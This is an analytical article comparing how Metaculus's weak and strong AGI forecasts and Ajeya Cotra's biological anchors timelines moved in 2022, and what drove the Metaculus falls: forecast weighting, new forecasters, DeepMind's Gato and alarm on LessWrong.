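# The 2022 shortening of AGI timelines: Metaculus forecasts and the biological anchors model compared

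## What the two forecasts measured

In 2022, two closely watched forecasts of when advanced artificial intelligence would arrive each moved about a decade earlier. One came from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability forecasts into one community forecast. The other came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who in 2020 had circulated a long report on the subject, usually called "biological anchors".

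In April 2022, Metaculus's date for the first "weakly general" AI system fell to 2033 within a week, after hovering around the 2040s for about a year. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), called this the sharpest correction in the forecast's two-year history, though he added that the date had also been 2033 in 2020. AI laboratories published several striking results that spring. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been training language models inefficiently, and Google presented PaLM, a very large language model. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption pictures and steer a robot arm. Cotra wrote in a post of 2 August that her median date had moved from about 2050 to 2040, which Stein-Perlman (2022) reported on another forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

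The two forecasts are for different events, which complicates comparing the crowd's reaction to the news, which came within days, with the expert's, which came in August. Cotra's 2020 report also contains a third number that is easy to mistake for her own opinion.

### Medians, FLOP and orders of magnitude

A forecaster on Metaculus spreads probability over a range of possible dates. The site combines these forecasts and takes the median as the community date, so a community date of 2033 means a 50% chance that the event happens by 2033. The range around the median can be wide. In a comparison of AI forecasts by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, a Metaculus forecast with a median of 2039 gave a 10% chance by 2025 and reached 90% only in 2193.

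Because the spread is so wide, a moderate change in belief can move the median by many years. The same forecast gave 29% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, an average of about 1.7 percentage points per year. At that rate, moving 17 percentage points of probability from after the median to before it makes the median ten years earlier.

Cotra, like other researchers, measures the computation used to train an AI model in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, PaLM took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is 25 times as much, or a little more than one order of magnitude. Cotra's estimates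 of the training computation a world-changing model would need spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, as she told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021.

### The weak and the strong AGI question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. That definition is too vague to settle a forecast, so Metaculus uses lists of tests.

The weak AGI question, number 3479 on the site, dates from January 2020. Forecasters estimate when a single system that passes four tests will become publicly known. The full text, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person:

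- **Conversation.** The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. Judges converse with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which, and the machine has to persuade them that the human is the machine.
- **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test on sentences that a reader can only interpret with everyday knowledge. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?)
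- **School mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The training data may contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **A video game.** It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

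A single integrated system has to do all of this, rather than a bundle of specialised programs, and it should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The date that counts is when the system and its abilities were first publicly described, even if the judgement comes later.

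Some of these conditions are harder to meet than they look. A language model trained on a large part of the web may well have read more than ten SAT exams, in which case even an excellent score would not count. The conversation test may be the hardest of the four, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues, because it is the only one with human opponents trying to make the system fail. Even so, a system could meet all four conditions and still be well short of human equivalence. In April 2022, Astral Codex Ten described them as advanced things that AI could not yet do, but that would not make a system "totally equivalent to humans in any way".

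The strong AGI question, number 5121, also calls for one integrated system and four tests, but this time the standard is that at least some humans can pass them. The older wording survives in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money:

- **Conversation.** The Turing test lasts two hours, the participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans.
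- **Robotics.** Given written instructions and suitable robot hardware, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- **Knowledge.** On a question-and-answer collection by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers many academic and professional subjects, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- **Programming.** It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding exercises, and only its first answer to each problem counts.

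Metaculus has since loosened the knowledge test. By February 2026, Metaculus' *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* required only the 90% average, with no minimum for each subject. A system that scored 60% in one subject and 95% in the others would fail the older version and pass the newer one. The change is small, but it means that the community date from that month (April 2033) and the dates from 2022 are forecasts for slightly different questions.

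Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that on 31 October 2022 the community date was 2028 on the weak question and 2040 on the strong one. Forecasters on both questions had access to the same news. Differences in who chose to answer may explain a little of the twelve-year gap, but most of it must come from the questions' different tests.

### Transformative AI

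Cotra's target includes no tests. It comes from Open Philanthropy, which, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, had about $20 billion to give away and probably supplied most of the money in AI safety. A foundation in that position has to divide its money between AI and other causes, and the right split depends partly on how soon the technology might arrive.

The foundation's earlier view rested on little public evidence. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and said this drew on many undocumented conversations. In her report, Cotra tried to supply an explicit argument. She told Filan that the most important question for the foundation was whether there was a good case that transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within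 ten to twenty years. If there was, the foundation could put more money into AI and make specific bets on the institutions and methods likely to be involved. If she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive in the next thirty years, she would have expected the foundation to turn to slower work, such as programmes for high-school students.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept taking this to mean something smaller, which Muehlhauser attributed in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger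 than the changes around the Black Death and the two world wars.

Cotra's report defines transformative AI in economic terms, as AI that raises the world economy's annual growth rate to 20–30%, roughly ten times the present rate, as Davidson (2021) sets out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. This would cut the time the world economy takes to double from about 25 years to two and a half.

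An effect this large does not require a machine that can do everything. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be broader than AGI, so that a system that greatly accelerated science could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Cotra likewise thought that a model could be somewhat less capable than a human overall and still be transformative. A system might therefore transform the economy without being able to assemble a model car, one of the four tests in the strong AGI question, while a system that passed all four might be too expensive or unreliable to do so. The weak AGI question is easier to compare with transformative AI, because a program that chats convincingly, does school mathematics and plays an old video game need not change economic growth.

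### The model's output and Cotra's own view

The 2020 model predicts transformative AI indirectly. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using brains and evolution as guides, and then when some project could afford that much. According to Epoch AI, the result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

The biological anchors model uses affordable computation as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI could come sooner if many specialised systems did the job together, or later if developers had the computing power but lacked the data. In a passage of the report that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expected the model to overstate the probability in the very near term, when a few years would be too short to build everything else needed, and to understate it in the long run, when researchers would probably have found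 another route. For 10 to 50 years ahead, she was unsure which error would be larger, so she used the output as a rough estimate.

Cotra rounded her median from 2052 to "about 2050" to avoid a false air of precision, according to Epoch AI. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she wrote that a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036 were roughly close to her overall view in 2020, although her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot". In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the work, she warned that the numbers were very much in flux and asked readers not to share the key charts on social media, since the conclusions were not yet her employer's official view.

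In 2020, the model's output and Cotra's overall median were nearly the same number, so confusing them made little difference. In August 2022, she moved her own median by ten years, but the output of the 2020 model did not change.

| Number | What it dates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Community date, weak AGI question | One system passes four fairly easy tests | 2040s until early April 2022; 2033 in mid-April; 2028 on 31 October 2022 |
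| Community date, strong AGI question | One system passes four harder tests, including robotics | 2040 on 31 October 2022 |
| Output of the biological anchors model | Computation for a transformative model becomes affordable | 2052 (published in 2020) |
| Cotra's overall median | Transformative AI arrives | About 2050 in 2020; 2040 in August 2022 |

### Why changes compare better than levels

Read down the last column without the middle one, and the table invites bad conclusions. By October 2022 Cotra and the strong AGI question both stood at 2040, which looks like agreement, but one date refers to world economic growth and the other to a list that includes a toy car. The same thing had happened in February of that year, when Astral Codex Ten observed that a Metaculus forecast shared the model's median of 2052 exactly. (Alexander allowed that the forecasters might simply have read Cotra's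 report.)

A 2022 forecasting tournament gives good evidence of how much the definition affects a forecast, because one group answered questions under several definitions. Its "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-range questions, gave a 50% chance that by 2060 a system would pass a list of tests harder than Metaculus's weak list and easier than its strong one. In a later survey, Hadshar reports, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply as that would. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and some of the answers contradict each other, so the exact figures deserve little trust. Still, the drop from 50% to under 4%, even with ten more years allowed, is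 far too large to be noise.

Definitions affect changes in a forecast much less than they affect the forecast itself. If a question's wording stays fixed, a demanding definition makes the forecast date later both before and after the news, so subtracting one date from the other removes most of that effect. The remaining difference reflects a change in what people believe or in who is answering.

Comparing how many years each forecast moved is imperfect. Cotra kept her definition of transformative AI, but by 2022 she had come to think that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough to bring it about, a lower bar than she had pictured in 2020. Equal shifts in years can also be different shares of the time remaining. The Metaculus forecast's fall from the early 2040s to 2033 removed about half of the time that remained in April 2022, while Cotra's ten-year shift removed a little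 over a third of the 28 years left under her earlier forecast.

Metaculus keeps a running record, so a sharp fall in the community's predicted date for AGI can be timed to within days. But Cotra published her numbers in September 2020 and again in August 2022, and she could have changed her mind at any time between the two.

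## How the Metaculus dates moved from 2020 to the end of 2022

Metaculus's weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened on 18 January 2020, and its strong question followed on 23 August. Most of the figures in circulation for the next two years come from people who looked at the site and wrote down the forecast date in a blog post or comment. A forecast recorded on the day is good evidence, but several of the best-known figures were read later from the curve on the site's chart, which is less precise.

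### The weak question before April 2022

The Decoder's spring 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the community date for the weak question at 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people were forecasting. In the discussion of Leong (2022), *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, a commenter named Greg Colbourn said the date reached a low of 2032 in August 2020. Another commenter found it at 2032 in November 2020 as well. It then moved later, reaching 2047 by October 2021, according to Colbourn.

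All of these dates are second-hand, since the two commenters were writing in April 2022 and The Decoder a year later. The low point is the most reliable, because Scott Alexander separately gave 2033 for 2020. The starting date of 2050 deserves less weight because it came from 20 forecasters, and with so few, a handful of new ones can move the median by years.

The date had already come down from its peak before any of the spring's results appeared. Leong described the 2036 date he saw on 12 April as six years earlier than previous estimates, which puts the old date at 2042. David Johnston, a forecaster on the question, also remembered the community forecast as 2042 in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). The Decoder reports that the forecast was October 2042 "about a year ago". If Colbourn read the peak correctly, the weak date came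 forward by about five years between October 2021 and the end of March 2022.

### April to December 2022

DeepMind posted the Chinchilla paper on 29 March. Google announced PaLM on 4 April, and two days later OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions. Leong's post went up early on 12 April, when the Metaculus date was 2036. By 18 April, when Astral Codex Ten covered the drop, the date was 2033.

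*Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), by a blogger who had read that post, logs the Metaculus date from 19 to 21 April. At about 2 p.m. on the first day it was November 2032. It was 14 June 2032 at 4:42 that afternoon, 6 February 2032 early the next morning, and 30 January 2032 on the morning of 21 April. The date had moved more than nine months earlier in under two days. The number of forecasters had also grown, from 284 to 354 in the month before 12 April, according to a comment on Leong's post, so the April median came from a slightly different group than the March one.

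DeepMind released Gato on 12 May. The next forecast in the log, from 19 June, was 9 January 2029, three years earlier than the forecast from 21 April. Gato is the obvious event in between, but the two forecasts are 59 days apart, so it is unclear how much of the shift came after the release.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI may kill everyone, gives a closer date for the move. In a reply to Jotto999, he said he had commented publicly on the Metaculus forecasts twice, on 18 April about a shortening of about five years and on 12 May about a further shortening of the same size. He did not say which question he had been looking at in May. Taking five years off the weak question's late-April date would give the start of 2027, which is earlier than any other reading from 2022, so he was probably rounding generously or looking at the strong question. Either way, his May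 remark suggests that a large move was visible on the day Gato was released.

The weak date then held fairly steady. The blogger found 5 March 2029 on 22 June and 21 March 2029 on 3 July. Metaculus also recorded one figure from that week itself, because forecasters had been betting their reputations on it: Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked where the site's best forecasters would put AGI on 1 July 2022, and the answer was June 2030. The question page does not tie that figure to either AGI question by number. It opened five weeks before the strong question existed, though, and June 2030 lies much closer to the weak question's date that week, so it very likely refers to the weak one. If so, the top forecasters were about a year more cautious than the community as a whole. (When this side question closed on 26 April, its own community forecast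 was May 2035, with only a 25% chance of anything before May 2031.)

Hadshar puts the weak date at 2028 on 31 October. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and on 9 December the weak date was 30 October 2027. The blogger wondered in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) whether ChatGPT had "moved the needle" and concluded that if so, it was not by much. The figures are consistent with this. Hadshar gives only the year, so the date moved by between two and fourteen months in nearly six weeks, and ChatGPT had been out for only nine days of that time.

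### The strong question

The strong question also fell twice in spring 2022, but the second fall did not last.

Its date before the first fall is uncertain. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Jotto999's post, described Metaculus going from 2052 to 2035, and Alexander had also compared 2052 with the output of Cotra's model in February. Two other accounts imply a later peak. The Decoder puts the strong date at mid-2057 "a year ago", meaning spring 2022. A team in the forecasting tournament that Hadshar describes wrote that Metaculus had AGI at 2042, after a drop of 15 years "in recent months", which also implies 2057. Both dates could be right if the forecast rose by five years between February and the end of March.

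The first firm reading is from 20 April. Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, had asked what dates people believed in, and a commenter copied out the Metaculus forecasts. The strong question had a median of 2045, with a 25% chance by 2032 and a 75% chance by 2067. The weak question had a median of 2032, with a 25% chance by 2026 and a 75% chance by 2044. The strong question's median had therefore moved seven years earlier from 2052, or twelve years earlier if it had been at 2057.

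Gato's release brought the strong date forward by another ten years or so. Bensinger's 2035 comes from the discussion of a post dated 20 May, about a week after the release. In a later comment there, a reader called artifex gave 28 June 2036 for a day in July and 30 July 2043 for a day in September. (He didn't give the question number, but he must mean the strong date, because the weak one was in 2029 in July.) He picked those days to show that the date swings by more than five years in both directions, so they may well be extremes. Even allowing for that, the strong date in September was only about two years earlier than it had been before Gato. On 31 October it was 2040.

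The gap between the weak and strong dates was 13 years on 20 April, about 7 in July and 12 at the end of October. The weak date moved earlier in May and June and stayed there, while the strong date also moved earlier but had moved most of the way back by September.

The table sets the readings beside the releases. "Later" marks a figure that somebody wrote down well after the day it refers to.

| Date | AI release | Weak AGI question | Strong AGI question | Who recorded it |
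|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | | 2050 | | The Decoder, later |
| August 2020 | | 2032 | | Colbourn, replying to Leong, later |
| November 2020 | | 2032 | | Another reply to Leong, later |
| October 2021 | | 2047 | | Colbourn, replying to Leong, later |
| February 2022 | | | 2052 | Alexander, at the time |
| Around March 2022 | | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder, later |
| 29 March 2022 | Chinchilla | | | |
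| 4 April 2022 | PaLM | | | |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | | | |
| 12 April 2022 | | 2036 | | Leong, same day |
| 18 April 2022 | | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten, same day |
| 20 April 2022 | | February 2032 | 2045 | Weak: *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*; strong: a reply to Gaensbauer; both same day |
| 12 May 2022 | Gato | | | |
| After 12 May 2022 | | | 2035 | Bensinger, replying to Jotto999 |
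| 19 June 2022 | | January 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*, same day |
| July 2022 | | March 2029 | June 2036 | Weak: *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?*, same day; strong: artifex, replying to Jotto999, later |
| September 2022 | | | July 2043 | artifex, replying to Jotto999, later |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar, later |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | | | |
| 9 December 2022 | | October 2027 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]*, same day |

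People also kept using old figures. The tournament team that gave 2042 for the strong question wrote elsewhere in its notes that the weak date had moved six years closer in 2022, which was the size of the fall on 12 April. The team also mentioned Gato, so it was writing after mid-May, and by 19 June the date had fallen by more than ten years since the start of the year.

### A straight line through the strong question

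In March 2023, Gabe M commented on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) with a plot of the strong question's whole history, showing the forecast date for AGI against the day of the forecast. A straight line fitted to the points showed the forecast date moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year. If that trend continued, the forecast date would match the current date on 9 October 2025, when forecasters would supposedly expect AGI immediately. Fitting only the forecasts from 2022 onwards gave a shift of 16 years per year and a match on 31 October 2023. Both days have passed, and the question was still open in February 2026.

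It is easy to check the lines against the separate readings. The first one amounts to

forecast date = 2025.77 − 5.5 × (today's date − 2025.77),

which gives about 2046 for February 2022 and late 2039 for March 2023. The community date was about 2052 in that February, and in that March it was about ten years away, so around 2033. The line is six years too early near the peak and more than six years too late at the end, as one would expect of a straight line drawn through a rise followed by a fall. The slope was also sensitive to the data: Gabe M first got 6.5 years per year, and it changed to 5.5 when he downloaded the forecasts again.

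The readings don't show the steady loss of 16 years per year that the steeper line assumes. The date plunged in April and May 2022, rose over the summer and then fell again. The steeper line therefore does better only at some points. It gives October 2039 for 31 October 2022, when the actual date was 2040, and about 2033 for March 2023. But for mid-July 2022 it gives 2044, eight years later than artifex's reading, and just after Gato it is off by more than eleven years.

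### Did the break come in December 2021?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, looked at the same plot and saw an inverted V. The strong date had drifted later through all of 2021 and then, in his words, dropped "like a stone". He suggested fitting two straight lines that meet at a break point, in place of one. To his eye the break fell in about December 2021, and that puzzled him. Had it come in February 2022 or later, he could have pointed to Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato or DALL-E 2, but he could remember nothing pivotal from December. (The upward drift was odd too, since he remembered 2021 as a year full of evidence that larger models work better.)

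Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to place the break in a particular month, and that some forecasts from early 2022 had later dates than those from late 2021. He also thought that fitting a straight line had partly determined the result, since one could equally describe the history as a slow upward trend, a very steep drop in early 2022, and then a flat or gently falling line with a lot of noise. He did mention one possible cause near December, early work on getting language models to write out their reasoning step by step.

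The other readings favour dsj. The strong date was 2052 in February 2022 and, if the two accounts of a peak at 2057 are right, kept rising after that, so a turn in December is hard to defend. The weak date began to fall earlier, from 2047 in October 2021, which could be why a turn around the end of the year seems plausible. But that decline was slow, about five years over five or six months. The much faster fall, ten years in about three weeks, came in April, after Chinchilla.

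### What "shortening" means here

The usual description of 2022 as a shortening of timelines is fair for the strong question, measured from its peak. For the weak question, whether it is fair depends heavily on the starting point. By December 2022 the weak question's forecast date was 19 years earlier than in October 2021, but only a little over four years earlier than in August 2020.

April accounts for most of that difference. When Leong called the change massive on 12 April 2022, one person replying to him pointed out that the date was still four years later than in November 2020. By 20 April it was back at 2032, where it had been in the second half of 2020. Twenty months had passed, so AGI was now forecast to be about ten years away instead of twelve. The most dramatic weeks on the chart therefore reversed a drift towards later dates that had begun after November 2020.

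The weak date became earlier than its previous low only after that, moving from early 2032 to October 2027. About three of those four years of change occurred between 21 April and 19 June, a period that includes Gato's release.

This affects the comparison with Cotra, whose date moved by ten years between 2020 and August 2022. Over nearly the same interval, the Metaculus date for weak AGI went from 2032 to about 2029, so her date moved about three times as far as the crowd's.

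## Why the Metaculus dates fell so fast

The weak date fell by about ten years in three weeks of April 2022, and both dates fell again around Gato's release in May. Besides new evidence about AI, which is the obvious cause, several other things could have produced or magnified the falls. Metaculus gives recent forecasts far more weight than old ones, and dozens of new forecasters joined the weak question in April. Gato happened to match an awkward part of the question's wording. Alarm was also spreading through an online community that many of the forecasters belonged to.

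### How Metaculus weights forecasts

Metaculus explains the calculation in its documentation. The site keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e<sup>√n</sup>. For a question about a date, the site adds up the weighted probability curves before taking the median. (Metaculus has edited the documentation since 2022, but the weights appear to have been the same then.)

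The aim is a forecast that responds to big changes of opinion but not to a few odd answers. As a rule of thumb, on a question with N forecasters, about √N people must forecast or update to change the result substantially. The weak question had 354 forecasters on 12 April, so the rule gives about 19 people.

Working out the weights for 354 forecasters shows how steep they are:

| Forecasts | Share of the total with equal weights | Share with Metaculus's weights |
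|---|---|---|
| The newest one | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| The newest 10 | 2.8% | 25% |
| The newest 25 | 7% | 51% |
| The newest 70 | 20% | 87% |
| The oldest 177 | 50% | 0.3% |

The 25 most recent forecasters therefore held half the weight, while the least recent half together had about a tenth of the weight of the most recent forecaster.

Metaculus weights forecasts only by the order in which they were made, so a year-old forecast keeps its full weight if nobody has made one since. When few new forecasts come in, the community date can depend on the same few dozen people for months, but in a busy week a different few dozen can replace them almost completely.

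This helps explain the hour-by-hour movements in April. On 20 April the weak forecast had a quarter of its probability between 2026 and 2032, or roughly four percentage points per year. A new forecaster with 2.8% of the weight who put all of their probability before the current median would raise the chance of AGI by that date from 50% to 51.4%, bringing the median forward by about four months. On 19 April the weak date had fallen by about five months in one afternoon. One or two very confident forecasters could have caused that, or a handful of less confident ones.

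The weights explain why the dates fell so fast but not why they fell, since they would magnify a run of later forecasts just as much. They probably also explain part of the strong question's swing from 2036 in July to 2043 in September. For either date to fall, the most recent forecasts had to be earlier than the ones they displaced, either because forecasters had changed their minds or because different people were forecasting.

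### New forecasters

A community forecast can move without anyone changing their mind. In an example from the documentation, Alex gives an event 80% and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. The next day Cedar joins with 20%, and the forecast drops to 60%. Bailey later withdraws, and the forecast drops to 50%.

In a reply to Leong, Basil Halperin asked whether the date for the weak question had fallen because existing forecasters had moved their dates or because new ones with shorter timelines had joined. He argued that this would make no difference in a market with real money, where both kinds of trade carry information, but that on a forecasting site the fall might just reflect a change in who was answering. He noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354. Another person in the discussion counted about 60 arrivals in the previous few days, and suspected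 the cause was hype about the papers and "panic" on the forum LessWrong.

With equal weights, 70 newcomers could have moved the community date no earlier than the old group's 38th percentile. The median of all 354 forecasts has 177 on the early side. Even if all 70 newcomers were among those 177, the other 107 would come from the old group, and 107 is 38% of its 284 members.

Nobody recorded the earlier forecast's 38th percentile, but the forecast from 20 April allows a guess. Its 25th percentile was about four years away and its median about ten. If the earlier forecast, with a median of 2042, had the same proportions, its 25th percentile was around 2030 and its 38th around 2036, the date Leong saw on 12 April. Newcomers could have moved the date that far only if every one of them was certain that AGI would come before 2036. If all forecasters had equal weight, newcomers could not have moved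 it to 2032, where it stood eight days later.

With the actual weights, the limit does not apply. If the 70 newcomers were also the 70 most recent forecasters, they held 87% of the weight and largely determined the community date. But existing forecasters had read the same news and had reason to update their forecasts too. If 25 of them did so after the last newcomer arrived, those 25 would have held half the weight. Both cases are consistent with the count of 354.

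Metaculus had a second combined forecast, the "Metaculus prediction", that would have been harder for newcomers to move. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) reports that it gave more weight to people with accurate records, but that the site usually hid it until a question closed. The nearest substitute is the side question about the site's top forecasters, who on 1 July were only about a year more cautious than the community. Few people who joined in April can have been among them. If newcomers had caused the whole fall, forecasters with long records should still have been near 2040. Experienced forecasters had clearly moved too by July, but that movement includes any reaction to Gato, so it doesn't settle what caused the fall in April.

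Researchers could measure the effect of newcomers using Metaculus's log of who forecast what, and when. They would recalculate the community date on the weak question using only the later forecasts of people who already had a forecast on 28 March, the day before the Chinchilla paper. The effect would be the difference between that date and the published one.

A third possibility, which Halperin did not mention, is that some people moved the community date without changing their own forecasts. Metaculus counts a reaffirmed forecast as new, so somebody who had said 2028 for two years could have pulled the date forward in April by entering 2028 again. These people could be identified from the same log, and anyone recalculating the date would have to separate them from those who changed their forecasts.

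### Gato and the wording of the question

In May, forecasters had a more specific reason to revise the weak date. A month earlier, Ryan Carey had warned in a reply to Leong that AI had already almost solved each of the question's four tests separately. The remaining difficulty was that a single system had to pass all four. Then DeepMind released a single system that performed hundreds of unrelated tasks.

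Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe how they trained Gato on 604 tasks. They first turned every kind of data into the same format:

- Text becomes a series of word fragments, each with its own number.
- Pictures become small square patches.
- Button presses in a video game are already whole numbers.
- The forces on a robot's joints become whole numbers too, by rounding each to one of 1,024 levels.

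All of this goes into one long sequence, and a network of the type used for language models learns to predict the next word fragment or action. Gato usually gets the beginning of a successful demonstration to continue from, because it gets no label identifying the task.

Gato scored at least half as well as the expert system for the task on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play counts as zero. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. With a real robot arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as an earlier system built only for stacking. Its conversation was much weaker, and Reed and colleagues describe the replies as often superficial or factually incorrect. They kept the network small so that it could control the robot in real time. It had 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with PaLM's 540 billion.

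Gato did not pass any of the weak question's tests. *Montezuma's Revenge* is not among the 23 games, and Reed and colleagues report no results for the Winograd sentences or SAT mathematics. Even so, David Johnston, the forecaster who had remembered the community forecast as 2042, called Gato a substantial update and moved his own date from 2034 to 2026.

Johnston's reason was the question's wording, which required one system to handle both language tasks and game-playing. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build one. If researchers never took an interest in that combination, the question could stay open long after AI was good enough at each part. He was therefore forecasting the later of two dates, one for when AI would have the abilities and one for when somebody would combine them. Gato almost entirely removed the second as a source of delay, so his forecast could fall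 by eight years even if he learned nothing new about how soon AI would master SAT mathematics.

This is one person's account, but it gives a sound reason for a large and sudden revision. It also fits the fact that the weak date did not recover. Once somebody has built a combined system, forecasters no longer have to wonder whether anyone will try, so they have no reason to move the date later again.

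Several machine-learning researchers were unimpressed by Gato, and much of their evidence came from the Gato paper itself. Gato learned most of its games and robot tasks by imitating specialist systems that could already do them. It could therefore be little more than 600 existing skills stored in one place, which would make it weak evidence that general intelligence was any closer. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size only on Atari games, and it played them better than Gato did, beating the average human at 44.

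The real test of generality is whether learning some tasks makes it easier to learn others. Reed and colleagues checked this by leaving four tasks out of the training data and then giving a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each:

- **Swinging up a pole on a cart, and a simulated robot assembly task.** Training on everything else helped most, and training on related control tasks came second. Training on text and images alone made no difference or did harm.
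- **Collecting apples in a 3D world.** Training on tasks from the same simulated world was already nearly enough for a perfect score, so the rest of the data had little to add.
- **Atari boxing.** Earlier training did not help at all, and a network that started from nothing seemed to do better.

The most favourable result came from the robot. Gato's original training only included examples of the robot stacking red blocks on blue ones. After further training on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, together with some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task managed 0.5%. The skill did transfer, but to a close variant of a task Gato had been trained on. Gato was also unable to learn new tasks from a demonstration alone, partly because it could only process 1,024 pieces of data at once, which sometimes covered just a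 few moments of play.

The sceptics' reading is probably right about general intelligence, but it does little to weaken Johnston's argument. The weak question requires one system with four abilities, but those abilities don't have to help one another. A network that stored separate skills might qualify, provided it could also explain its answers. Someone who thought Gato taught researchers almost nothing could still have moved their forecast for the weak question years earlier.

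A large change was harder to justify on the strong question. It also requires a single system, so some of Johnston's reasoning applies, but Gato's block-stacking was no better than existing robotics and a long way from assembling a model car. Forecasters still brought the strong date forward by about ten years in May, and by September it had moved most of the way back. They may have overreacted at first and then absorbed the sceptics' points, or a different few dozen people may have made the most recent forecasts.

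### The alarm in April

The first fall halved the expected wait for weak AGI. Gato came out a month too late to explain it. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the fall seemed oddly large given the papers that preceded it. DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla did not seem to him to be bigger breakthroughs than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the past decade.

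Alexander suggested a social explanation. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where Eliezer Yudkowsky is a central figure. A debate there between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already moved a related Metaculus forecast by a few percentage points. In early April, Yudkowsky, whose research institute is called MIRI, published a post titled *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy*, saying he now expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Alexander thought the post contained nothing new about timelines but that its emotional tone had affected readers strongly. He admitted to being "kind of panicky" himself and worried about an information cascade.

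In a cascade, people treat each other's opinions as evidence without noticing that those opinions share a source. Suppose the April papers justified moving the date five years earlier. A forecaster reads them and makes that change, then sees that the community has also moved its date by five years, takes this as further evidence, and moves the date again. The forecaster has now counted the papers twice, because the community was responding to them too.

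Metaculus makes this possible because forecasters can see the community's median and quartiles when they enter their own numbers. The site hides the community forecast when a question first opens, so that the first few answers do not bias later ones, but the weak question had been open for two years. Johnston said that he deferred somewhat to the community. Such deference does not have to cause a cascade. A forecaster who picks a date between his own view and the community's will slow a fall, and the dates will overshoot only if people treat the fall itself as new evidence.

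Alarm spread quickly. Within days of the PaLM announcement, a LessWrong user posted *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), citing PaLM and two other results from the same week. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.) The user saw a more than 30% chance that only three to seven years remained before AI systems became extremely dangerous, and wanted the movement's leaders to start a campaign among AI experts for limits on computing power.

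On 10 April the user retracted the post, called it rash and ill-conceived, and apologised. The user withdrew the call for a campaign but stood by the probabilities, and still thought the recent news had shortened timelines across the field.

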